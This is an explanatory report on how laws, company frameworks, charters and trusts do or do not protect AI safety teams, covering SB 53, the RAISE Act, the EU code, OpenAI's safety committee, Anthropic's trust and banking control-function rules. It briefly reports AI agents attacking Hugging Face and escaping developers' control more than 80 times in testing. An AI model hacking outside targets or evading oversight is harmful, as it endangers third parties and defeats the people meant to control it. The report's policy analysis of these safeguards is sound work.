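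California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the Hugging Face attack. Bonta blamed an "internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reported that the lawsuit accuses the company of creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI company has found. California wants court-ordered safeguards and $2,500 per violation (Bonk, 2026, *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*).

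Neither of those legal grounds makes it unlawful to close a safety team. But a closure could be used as evidence in a case like this one, because it may help show that a company knew about a risk and reduced the staff managing it. That gives a company's lawyers a reason to advise against a careless closure, though a lawsuit comes only after something has gone wrong.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, before OpenAI broke up Mission Alignment and reorganized Preparedness. It requires companies that develop the most advanced models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks (Morrison Foerster, 2025). The framework must cover, among other subjects, the "internal governance practices" that ensure the company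 follows it (Mayer Brown, 2025).

SB 53 does not require those practices to include a safety team. It sets no minimum for staff, budget or independence, so OpenAI could have closed all four of its safety teams without violating it.

A developer can still bind itself by naming a team in its framework. If the framework said that a Preparedness team would test every model, and the company disbanded the team without amending the framework, it would no longer be complying with it. An analysis by the California Legislature confirms that the attorney general could then seek a civil penalty. SB 53 would let the company close the team and avoid the penalty by amending the framework, but the company would have to publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

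A company takes on more legal risk by making a specific promise than a vague one, so SB 53 gives lawyers a reason to keep team names, sizes and budgets out of the framework.

The penalties are also small. Lawmakers cut the maximum from $10 million to $1 million per violation before passing the bill, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. CTech reported in August 2026 that OpenAI's revenue was running at about $40 billion a year, or $1 million roughly every 13 minutes. The embarrassment of being found in violation would probably worry the company more than the fine.

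Two other provisions of SB 53 could help reveal a closure. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. A company that falsely denied closing a safety team might violate that rule, so a public denial is more credible in California than it was before 2026. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Officials might notice if those summaries became less detailed after a reorganization, but the summaries are confidential.

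#### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI has two documents that describe how it manages severe risks. The *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own policy and is stricter in several respects. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, serves as OpenAI's required framework under SB 53 and as the public summary of the one it needs under the European Union's code of practice.

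| | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm it addresses | Death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident |
| Models with "Critical" abilities | Halt further development until the company has specified adequate safeguards | No explicit halt; no deployment while the remaining risk is unacceptable |
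| Models used only inside OpenAI | Covers major new agents, and models still in development at the Critical level | Covers some internal use, where a model might evade oversight |
| Outside testing | OpenAI will use it when it considers deeper testing necessary and good testing is available | OpenAI "may" ask for outside input |
| Internal safety committee | Reviews the evidence on each major release and recommends what to do | Advises on whether risks are acceptable; may propose changes to the framework |
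| Named safety team | None | None |

Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework a "watered-down" version of the older one. That is fair for the rules on halting development and outside testing. But the newer framework also covers smaller disasters, as SB 53 requires, and the manipulation of public opinion, which OpenAI removed from its own policy in 2025. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires.

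The commitments that go beyond the law are also the hardest to enforce. If OpenAI kept developing a model after its policy required it to stop, it would not necessarily violate the *Frontier Governance Framework*, so it might owe no penalty under SB 53. In that case, the attorney general would need another argument, such as that OpenAI had misled the public about its policy.

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promised to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. According to the coalition Not For Private Gain, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical for hacking without having done so. It paused many tasks involving the model while it strengthened security, continued others, and restarted its largest training run on August 28. The coalition objects that the company was improvising safeguards it should have specified in advance. OpenAI had said ten days earlier that it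 would update the policy.

In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its published policy required. OpenAI denied the accusation, and three months later it published the narrower framework. OpenAI may simply have wanted one document for California and Europe, but the new text also gave critics fewer specific promises to check.

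##### What the frameworks promise the safety staff

OpenAI's first *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, assigned the "on-the-ground work" to the Preparedness team by name, but the 2025 version no longer named the team. If the 2023 version had been OpenAI's SB 53 framework in July 2026, OpenAI would have had to publish an amendment, with reasons, to disband the team. The public would then have had an official record instead of having to decide whether to believe a newspaper report or a denial.

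OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on who is responsible for managing risk, which names two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, but no safety team, and gives no headcount or budget. The "Head of Preparedness" appears only in a list of people who may propose changes to the document. OpenAI could probably leave that post empty for years without violating the framework, since several others on the list could propose the changes.

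The framework refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail. The attorney general might argue that this makes the appendix binding too, but that would protect the safety staff very little. Under the appendix, OpenAI's leadership appoints the members of the internal safety committee for one-year terms, decides what resources the work receives, and may make decisions without the committee. "Leadership" means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. The nonprofit's board can reverse a decision about a model, but the appendix does not require anyone to ask the board before breaking up a team.

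SB 53 allows companies to redact parts of their published frameworks, for instance to protect trade secrets, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains. The bigger problem is that OpenAI's framework said very little about its safety staff to begin with. California has not yet shown how much detail it expects on internal governance. If the attorney general insisted that companies name the unit responsible for each main task, SB 53 could reveal many more closures without being amended.

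#### Protection for people who report a closure

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of serious AI incidents, which describes most members of a safety team. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a superior about a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. Large developers must also set up an anonymous internal channel for such disclosures and update their officers and directors on the reports at least once a quarter.

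Under *SB 53*, a member of a disbanded team could report that the closure had left a specific catastrophic risk unmanaged, or that it violated the company's framework. The public might not learn of the report, because the law exempts such reports from California's public records law. The law's whistleblower protection does not cover someone who goes to a newspaper, which is how several of the closures became known.

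It also does not give anyone a right to stay on a safety team. An employee dismissed after making a report would have to show that the report contributed to the dismissal. The employer would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This standard is demanding, but a company that reorganized a whole department for documented business reasons might meet it.

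Someone whom OpenAI moved from testing models for biological risks to improving a health product might also no longer meet the definition of a protected employee, although California's general whistleblower law would still protect reports of legal violations. According to the Assembly's analysis, lawmakers removed contractors from the bill. AI companies often rely on outside specialists for safety testing, so this excludes some people who would know what a closure had changed.

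### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not apply to any of the closures in the table. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 72 hours. The attorney general will be able to seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

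Like SB 53, the RAISE Act does not require a developer to keep a safety team. The legislature's original version would have required developers to designate senior staff responsible for compliance. Outsiders would have had a specific person to ask about, but a company could have met the requirement with one executive and no team.

New York's main addition is a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services that will oversee large AI developers and report on them every year. Its staff could ask a company who had taken over a closed team's work before an accident happened. The office's usefulness here will depend on how many experts it hires and how closely it looks at a company's internal organization.

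The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but New York's general labor law protects workers who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. That law also covers former employees and many independent contractors, so it protects more of the people involved in safety testing than SB 53 does.

Other legislators are using these laws as models. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed federal rules based on SB 53, the RAISE Act and an Illinois bill, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. A federal law that copied SB 53's section on internal governance would leave companies nationwide as free to close their safety teams as they are in California.

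### The European Union's code of practice

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closest to requiring a real safety function. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to define who is responsible for managing severe risks at each level of the company, and to give those people appropriate staff, money, information and computing power. A signatory that promised its safety researchers a fifth of its computing power and then withheld it would have to explain why the amount they received was enough.

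The code also distinguishes executives who manage the risks of their own projects from those who support and monitor that work. A company is presumed to meet this part of the code if, among other things, the monitoring executive does not also run research or product development. Signatories agree to give the staff who assess risks enough independence to reach unbiased conclusions.

OpenAI signed the code, but its July 2026 merger fits awkwardly with this model. Glaese's title covers both research and safety. If Glaese is also the executive who monitors risk under the code, OpenAI cannot rely on the presumption and must show that its arrangement works equally well. OpenAI may have given that job to someone else, such as its chief compliance officer. The *Frontier Governance Framework* doesn't specify who monitors risk, but it is only a public summary, and the full version sent to the EU's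 AI Office may be more specific.

The code would probably not have stopped OpenAI from breaking up the Preparedness team, because the company could assign the same responsibilities to people elsewhere. But the AI Office could ask who those people were, what resources they had and whether they were independent enough, though outsiders might never see the answers.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused. A company that ignores the code must still obey the AI Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but does not specify how they must organize their staff. The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on August 2, 2026, days after the reported end of the Preparedness team. A similar reorganization today would carry more legal risk in Europe than that one did, particularly if the company's risk assessments then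 worsened.

### The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act

No federal law specifically protects people who report dangers from AI. Existing statutes cover some related reports, such as those about securities fraud, but an employee who believes a model is dangerous may have no evidence that the company has broken any law.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of that gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties, and Representatives Obernolte and Lieu introduced a House version. It has not become law and faces the same January 3 deadline as the CAISI bills.

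The bill would protect employees and contractors who report to regulators, to Congress or inside the company. It would cover reports of a violation of federal law, or of a company's failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. It would therefore protect a researcher who reported that a company had closed the team working on a known danger without reassigning its work, even if the closure was legal. SB 53 is narrower and protects only reports about catastrophic risks or violations of SB 53 itself.

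The bill would also stop employers from using contracts to take these rights away. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public in May 2024, the same month its Superalignment team ended.

Under the bill, an employee who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor, then go to federal court if the department took too long. The remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, but the bill would not require the company to rebuild the employee's former team.

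## Company charters, trusts and agreements with state attorneys general

A company can promise its safety staff more than any current law requires, but the managers who make the promise can usually withdraw it. To make the promise last, the company has to give someone else the power to block changes. It can write the promise into its charter, the founding document filed with the state, which directors of a Delaware company generally cannot amend without a stockholder vote. It can also issue a special class of shares whose holder elects directors, sign a contract with an outsider who can sue to enforce it, or put money into a trust and give up the right to take it back.

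OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have each tried some of these. These arrangements mostly protect boards, committees and trustees, and give very little protection to the employees who test models.

### OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, and state attorneys general supervise charities. When OpenAI proposed in 2024 to end the nonprofit's control of its business, the attorneys general of Delaware and California could therefore threaten to object. OpenAI changed its plan, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose charter obliges directors to weigh a stated public purpose.

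In October 2025 the two attorneys general agreed not to object to the new structure, in return for a list of commitments. The fullest public version is the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). Delaware issued a parallel statement with most of the same terms, which the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarizes. These are the California terms that matter most for safety oversight:

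1. The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) belongs to the nonprofit's board. The company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over its actions on safety and security.
2. The committee can require safety measures, including halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release.
3. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board and may not sit on the company's. The chair can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the information that its directors regularly get.
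4. When the company's directors decide safety and security issues, they may consider only OpenAI's mission. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.
5. The nonprofit alone appoints the company's directors, through a special class of shares called Class N. The company needs the nonprofit's written approval to change its mission or weaken those shares.
6. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority.
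7. The Superior Court in San Francisco decides disputes, and the agreement ends only if OpenAI and the attorney general both consent in writing.

If OpenAI's chief executive wanted to release a model that the SSC had halted, the company's board could not properly overrule the committee, because the committee belongs to a separate organization with a contractual right to approve. The nonprofit's board could reduce the committee's powers, but it would first have to warn the attorney general, who could ask a court to intervene. Management alone could not overrule the committee or reduce its powers, a protection that OpenAI's Preparedness team lacks.

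The fourth term is unusual because directors of a public benefit corporation normally balance the public purpose against the stockholders' interests, but OpenAI's directors may not do so on safety. The rule restricts what directors may consider more than what they may decide. According to the Delaware Department of Justice, OpenAI's mission of benefiting all of humanity includes safe development. But the rule does not specify how much risk is too much, so a director who sincerely believed that a quick release would benefit humanity could vote for it. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by an advocacy site, complains that OpenAI dropped explicit references to safety from its mission statement during the restructuring.

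Other states could not easily get similar terms from other AI companies. Bonta and Jennings, the two attorneys general, had leverage because OpenAI held charitable assets and wanted to restructure, whereas Google, Meta and Anthropic have never been charities.

### What the agreements leave open

The largest gap in protection is below board level. The California agreement does not mention any safety team, minimum headcount or budget. OpenAI dissolved its mission alignment team and reorganized its preparedness work while the agreement was in force, and neither step obviously violated the agreement.

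Two of the terms might still have given the nonprofit a say. The committee has the right to approve company actions "relating to safety and security," which could include breaking up the team that assesses catastrophic risks. The company must also give the nonprofit, free of charge, the staff and resources it reasonably needs for its mission. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. The board could therefore demand ten full-time evaluators for the committee, and the company would be contractually required to provide them.

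The contracts that define these rights are not public, and neither is the 2024 board resolution that sets out the committee's authority. It is unknown whether the committee has ever claimed a say over OpenAI's internal teams.

The committee's members have little protection against removal either. The agreement names Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor, as the first chair but sets no term and no grounds for removal. The nonprofit's board could replace Kolter with any director who is not on the company's board. The agreement also sets no minimum number of members or meetings for the committee.

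The nonprofit must give the attorney general at least 21 days' notice of some larger changes, such as a sale of control or a change to the company's mission. The agreement also requires advance notice of changes to the SSC's authority, but does not specify how many days. The attorney general cannot veto either kind of change, so an attorney general who disagreed would have to persuade a court that the nonprofit's directors were breaking the agreement or neglecting their duties. The nonprofit may also give up its Class N shares, which would end several of the protections.

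Investors also have some power over the company's directors. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) explains that a two-thirds vote of stockholders can remove directors, but stockholders other than the nonprofit cannot remove more than a third of the board in any 12 months. The nonprofit owned about 26% of the company when the restructuring closed. If every share carried one vote and the nonprofit opposed a removal, roughly 90% of the other shares would have to vote for it. The nonprofit would then choose the replacement. Investors could use this power to punish a cautious director, but it would be a slow way to take over the board.

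Only the attorney general and OpenAI are parties to the California agreement, so a safety researcher or a member of the public has no clear right to enforce it. Both attorneys general are elected, and a successor to Bonta might agree to end or weaken the agreement. If OpenAI's structure makes it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price, one expert quoted by Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if the company asked for changes. The Delaware statement gives some protection, since California's consent would not by itself release OpenAI from its commitments to Delaware.

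### The first year of the SSC under the agreements

The best evidence that the committee has real influence is Kolter's May 2026 testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit origins. Kolter told the court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and that at other times it had caused delays by asking for more information before its final review. He recalled no pushback, according to Not For Private Gain.

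This is encouraging, but OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when, or for how long. The committee existed before the agreement, so some of the delays may have come before it too. Management cooperated, so nobody has yet tested what would happen if it refused.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the committee's authority to oversee how OpenAI develops models. The power to halt releases would not have stopped models that were still in internal tests. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee's members about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

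#### Staff and overlapping boards

Not For Private Gain's September 2026 review found no public evidence that the nonprofit had any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The committee's members are part-time directors. Inside Philanthropy reported that the nonprofit had hired people to make grants and manage its operations, but that by the middle of the year it had not found an executive director, a search OpenAI announced in March. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in the Musk trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization."

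Without its own analysts, the committee depends on OpenAI to tell it what has gone wrong. It can question the company's safety staff, who know the models better than a separate office would, and duplicating all their work would be wasteful. But even two or three full-time employees of its own could read incident reports and decide which ones the directors need to see.

The two boards also consist mostly of the same people, which weakens the nonprofit's power to dismiss the company's directors, because most of its board members would be dismissing themselves. In July 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that David Vélez, the head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, the head of the financial company BNY, were joining both boards. Not For Private Gain pointed out that both men run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

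In principle, the overlap should matter least on safety issues, because a director must put the mission first on either board. Not For Private Gain warns that directors may find this hard in practice. It also objects to the nonprofit's own financial incentive. The nonprofit can stop a release, but the restructuring gave it a right to additional shares if the company's share value grows at least tenfold within 15 years, so it stands to gain a great deal from rapid growth.

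#### The deadlines

By late October 2026, OpenAI needed a second nonprofit director who, like Kolter, did not sit on the company's board. It had not named one when Not For Private Gain wrote its review. On September 9 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later evaluated models for the US government. Christiano joined the SSC and can attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

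OpenAI therefore met this deadline with about seven weeks to spare. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the "bare minimum," since nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still serve on both boards. The overlap supports that criticism, but the criticism undervalues the choice of person, because OpenAI could have filled the seat with someone less likely to cause trouble. The new director wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

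Christiano remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, the government's small testing office. To avoid a conflict of interest, he will stay out of all model evaluations there and everything there that concerns OpenAI. Because of the appointment, CAISI has lost some of the help of one of its best-known evaluators.

The other commitment is to report publicly, at least once a year, on the company's progress toward its mission. OpenAI had not published the first report by September 2026. Not For Private Gain considered it due around the anniversary of the restructuring in late October, which is the natural reading of "at least annually." But the agreement sets no calendar date, and OpenAI could argue that a report on its first full year may come after that year ends. The agreement also doesn't require the report to discuss the SSC, so OpenAI could publish on time without saying how often the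 committee had intervened.

### What California's lawsuit rests on

California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026 under nuisance and unfair competition laws. These laws apply to businesses whether or not they have an agreement with the state, so he did not need the 2025 agreement to sue. The opening allegations of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* don't mention the agreement, and he does not appear to be suing for a breach of it.

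One practical reason for that choice is that the agreement, unlike the Unfair Competition Law, contains no penalties. Another is that to win under the agreement, Bonta would have to identify a term that OpenAI broke, and most of the safety terms concern who may decide and on what grounds. Proving that directors had considered profit when they should have considered only the mission would be difficult. The complaint instead alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

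California is suing both OpenAI and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that is supposed to supervise the company's safety, and its complaint treats the two as one business. The complaint also quotes a warning of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and attributes it to current and former employees. The same words appear in Christiano's statement, so the state seems to be quoting a member of the SSC against OpenAI.

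The complaint also casts doubt on the agreement's reporting terms. OpenAI must make senior officials available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter and must update the office on its operations in time for those meetings. Yet according to the complaint, the office had to issue subpoenas about the security incidents and received little beyond public statements and redacted messages. OpenAI did admit to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If these allegations are accurate, regular meetings have been a poor substitute for a right to inspect documents.

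The agreement remains in force alongside the lawsuit because it expressly does not affect the parties' rights in other litigation. Bonta could still sue under it, or use his general power over charities to argue that the nonprofit's directors had failed to supervise the company. In such a case, a court would have to decide what the SSC is supposed to do, which the public documents do not clearly define.

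### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation, but it created the Long-Term Benefit Trust instead of having a parent charity. According to Anthropic's website, the trust has five trustees with expertise in subjects such as AI safety and national security. The company designed the trust so that the trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic's success.

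The trust's power comes from a class of stock, Class T, which lets it elect and remove some of the company's directors. At first it could choose one of five directors. The number it could choose was to rise in stages to three, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). Anthropic announced that directors appointed by the trust became a majority when Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

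Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing keeps this arrangement, and the trust will elect and remove a majority of the board. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, so it would have to act through the directors it chooses. It would also have to act through them to halt the release of a dangerous model, because it has no power to do so directly.

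#### The founders' 50.1%

The filing also gives Anthropic's seven co-founders a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose. The founders hold the share through a jointly owned company and decide its vote by majority, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. With all seven still in place, any four can therefore decide an ordinary stockholder vote, however many shares the public buys.

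This mainly changes who could weaken the trust. It does not let the founders replace the trust's directors in an ordinary election. Under the 2023 design, Anthropic expected most changes to need the trustees' agreement, but a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make changes without it. Critics saw this as a way for investors to disable the trust. Fortune described an academic paper that preferred Anthropic's structure to OpenAI's but identified the investors' power to end the arrangement as an important difference between them.

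The Class F share should make it much harder for outside investors to revolt. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees join them. Employees vote on certain special matters through another class of shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity.

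Whether this is an improvement depends on the threat. The founders have more reason than a pension fund to protect Anthropic's mission, and requiring employees' support gives the staff a say that OpenAI's staff lack. But the founders include the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the president, Daniela Amodei. The trust is supposed to check the people who run the company, who now hold much of the power to remove it. The trust would be most useful if the founders and the trustees disagreed over a dangerous model, but that is also when it would be most at risk.

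The special share held by Anthropic's founders will eventually disappear as they leave. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reported that the company's board will then divide into three groups of directors with staggered three-year terms. The staggered terms would make it harder for new investors to replace the board quickly. The trust would also face fewer powerful insiders.

| | OpenAI's SSC | Anthropic's trust |
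|---|---|---|
| Source of power | Nonprofit's control of the company, and a contract | Special class of stock |
| Power over a model's release | Can halt it | Only through the directors it elects |
| Separation from the company's board | Chair must be separate; 9 of the nonprofit's 11 directors serve on both boards | Trustees have no financial stake and choose a majority of the board |
| What directors weigh on safety | Only the mission | Stockholders' interests, the people affected and the public purpose |
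| Who could weaken it | Nonprofit's board, after notice to the attorney general | Trustees and the company together, or founders and employees together |
| Outside enforcement | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Mainly stockholders |

OpenAI's committee has the stronger legal powers, and Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business. A body with both strengths would be better than either. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee, but its directors must balance safety against the stockholders' financial interests. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* quotes the company as saying it wants to balance these interests with the public's.

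Enforcement is also weaker at Anthropic. No attorney general supervises it as a charity. Under Delaware law, stockholders can sue directors of a public benefit corporation for failing to balance the required interests, but only if they own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million. Going public will therefore let far more investors sue. But most of them will have bought the shares to make money, and courts usually defer to directors.

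### Meta's Oversight Board and money committed in advance

Neither structure guarantees money for a safety team. Meta, then called Facebook, tried to solve that problem in 2019 when it set up its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions to remove or leave up posts. The board's rulings on individual posts bind Meta, but its policy recommendations do not.

Facebook put $130 million for its Oversight Board into an irrevocable trust, so it could not take the money back. Meta added $150 million in 2022. The trust owns a separate company that employs the board's staff and pays its members, and trustees approve the budget. If Meta's managers disliked a ruling, they could not cancel the board's budget for that year, as a minister could do to the British AI Security Institute.

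Meta's Oversight Board is protected only until its money runs out. It needs new contributions every few years, so it still has a reason to stay on good terms with Meta. In 2024 the Washington Post reported that the board was preparing to lay off staff.

The trust also could not make Meta consult the board on the company's most important decisions. In January 2025 the board still had its money, staff and legal independence, but Meta ended its American fact-checking program and relaxed its rules on hateful speech without consulting the board. Three months later the board criticized Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure.

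An AI safety team would depend on its company even more than the Oversight Board depends on Meta. The Board mainly needs the disputed post, some background and time to think, while a team that tests models needs a great deal of computing power and access to unreleased systems. Trustees cannot buy that access from an unwilling developer, so a company that copied Meta's trust would also have to sign a contract promising access that the trustees or someone else could enforce.

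### DeepMind's attempt to separate from Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board, whose members it never publicly named. After the sale, DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for more autonomy. In May 2021 the Wall Street Journal reported that they had sought, among other ideas, a legal structure like those used by nonprofit groups. They argued that a single corporation should not control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

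Google ended the talks that spring. The newspaper reported that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would oversee DeepMind's work instead. Google had a reasonable case for refusing, since it had paid for years of expensive research and its stockholders might have asked why it should keep funding a laboratory it no longer controlled.

Only Google could grant DeepMind independence, and DeepMind's founders had little to bargain with. They could threaten to resign, but Google owned the company, its research and its computers, and no regulator had to approve the existing arrangement. In April 2023 Google merged the laboratory with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, without needing permission from anyone outside the company. OpenAI, by contrast, made its commitments when it needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. Anthropic created its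 trust while it was still a private company raising money, and investors who disliked the terms could stay away.

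## Protected control functions in banking, data protection and other industries

Control functions are the units that check a business from inside the company, and some companies already need consent before they remove a person who works in one. A bank in the European Union, for example, may not remove its head of risk management without prior approval from the directors who supervise its executives. Other laws restrict how companies treat compliance officers, data protection officers and nuclear quality inspectors, who also work in control functions.

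| Rule | Protects | Against | Who must consent | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Capital Requirements Directive, article 76(5) | A bank's head of risk management | Removal by management alone | Directors who supervise management | Up to 10% of annual net turnover for governance failures |
| US guidelines for large national banks | Chief risk executives | Removal or pay cuts by management alone | Board or its risk committee | Corrective order, then fines |
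| EU Digital Services Act, article 41 | Head of compliance at a very large platform | Removal without the board's knowledge | Management body | Up to 6% of worldwide turnover |
| GDPR, article 38(3) | Data protection officer | Dismissal or punishment for doing the job | Nobody; the reason decides | Up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| US nuclear rules, 10 CFR 50, Appendix B | Quality assurance staff | Pressure from cost and schedule | Nuclear regulator, if the program gets weaker | Fines; loss of license |
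| FTC order against Facebook (2019) | Compliance officers and an outside assessor | Removal by management alone | Majority of an independent board committee | Civil penalties |

### Banks

Article 76(5) of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 requires banks to have a risk management function that is independent of the units that lend and trade. According to the European Banking Authority (EBA), this function must take an active part in all material risk decisions. It must also be able to warn the supervisory directors without going through senior management.

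Suppose a bank's head of risk refuses to raise the limit on a profitable trading desk, and the chief executive wants to replace them with someone more flexible. The chief executive has to put the proposal to the supervisory directors before dismissing the head of risk. In a German bank, these directors form a separate board with no executives, and in a bank with a single board they are roughly the non-executive directors. The head of risk can also go to them first and explain the dispute.

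The directive lists no acceptable reasons for removal, so the directors may approve one simply because they trust the chief executive's judgment. It also does not state that a removal without their approval is void, so the dismissed person has to rely on national law. The rule is useful mainly because the directors hear about the conflict while they can still intervene. A 2024 amendment gave the heads of compliance and internal audit similar protection.

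American regulators also rely on the board. The Federal Reserve requires large bank holding companies to have a chief risk officer who reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued stricter guidelines in 2014 for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. They give the chief risk executive "unrestricted access" to the board and require the board or its risk committee to approve that person's appointment, removal and pay. Without the pay requirement, a chief executive who cannot dismiss a risk officer could cut the officer's bonus until the officer leaves. In December 2025 the OCC proposed raising the threshold to $700 billion, which would exempt most of the banks the guidelines covered.

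A rule about removing a chief risk officer does not stop a bank from leaving the post empty. Silicon Valley Bank had none for about eight months in 2022, although the Federal Reserve's rules required one. The bank failed in March 2023 after heavy losses on bonds and a run by its depositors. The vacancy was only one of its weaknesses, but it lasted through most of the year in which rising interest rates caused the bond losses.

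### Online platforms

EU legislators copied much of the banking rule into the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. Article 41 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations and has "sufficient authority, stature and resources." The head of compliance reports directly to the management body and can warn it about breaches of the act or serious risks to the public. The company may not remove the head without that body's prior approval. The company must also give the European Commission the head's name and contact details, which makes a long vacancy harder to hide.

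The rule for platforms is weaker. At a bank, the directors who supervise management must approve the removal, whereas a platform needs approval only from its management body, which may include the chief executive. A sole owner who is also the only director could approve the removal alone.

### Data protection officers

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organizations to appoint a data protection officer, who checks whether they handle personal data lawfully. These organizations include public bodies and companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. Under article 38(3), the organization may not instruct the officer on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalize the officer "for performing his tasks." It must also let the officer report directly to the highest level of management.

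#### Dismissal in a reorganization

The Court of Justice of the European Union examined those last words in *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022). Leistritz, a German company, hired a head of legal affairs in January 2018 and made her its data protection officer on February 1. In July it gave her notice, explaining that it was restructuring and would outsource both its legal advice and its data protection work.

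German law is much stricter than article 38(3). A company that is legally required to have a data protection officer may end that officer's employment only for "just cause," meaning facts so serious that the employer cannot reasonably be expected to wait out the notice period. The protection continues for a year after the officer leaves the role. The lower German courts held that Leistritz's restructuring did not amount to just cause. The Federal Labour Court then asked the Court of Justice whether a member state may protect officers more strongly than the GDPR does.

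The Court of Justice held that member states may give data protection officers more protection than article 38(3) does, as long as they do not force a company to keep an officer who is unqualified or fails to do the job. The court reasoned that the article bans removing or disadvantaging officers because of their work, but was not meant to govern the whole employment relationship, which belongs mainly to social policy.

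The Federal Labour Court ruled against the dismissal in August 2022, according to the law firm Bird & Bird. The ruling's headnotes, printed in Betriebs-Berater (2022), call the limit on the employer's freedom proportionate.

Leistritz gave an explanation much like the ones AI companies give when they break up safety teams. Under the GDPR alone, an officer who loses their job in a reorganization has to show that the dismissal was linked to their work, and a careful company will leave little evidence of a link. German law does not require the officer to prove a motive. The Court of Justice has gone further in protecting the heads of public data protection authorities, who can normally finish their terms even when a government reorganizes the authority.

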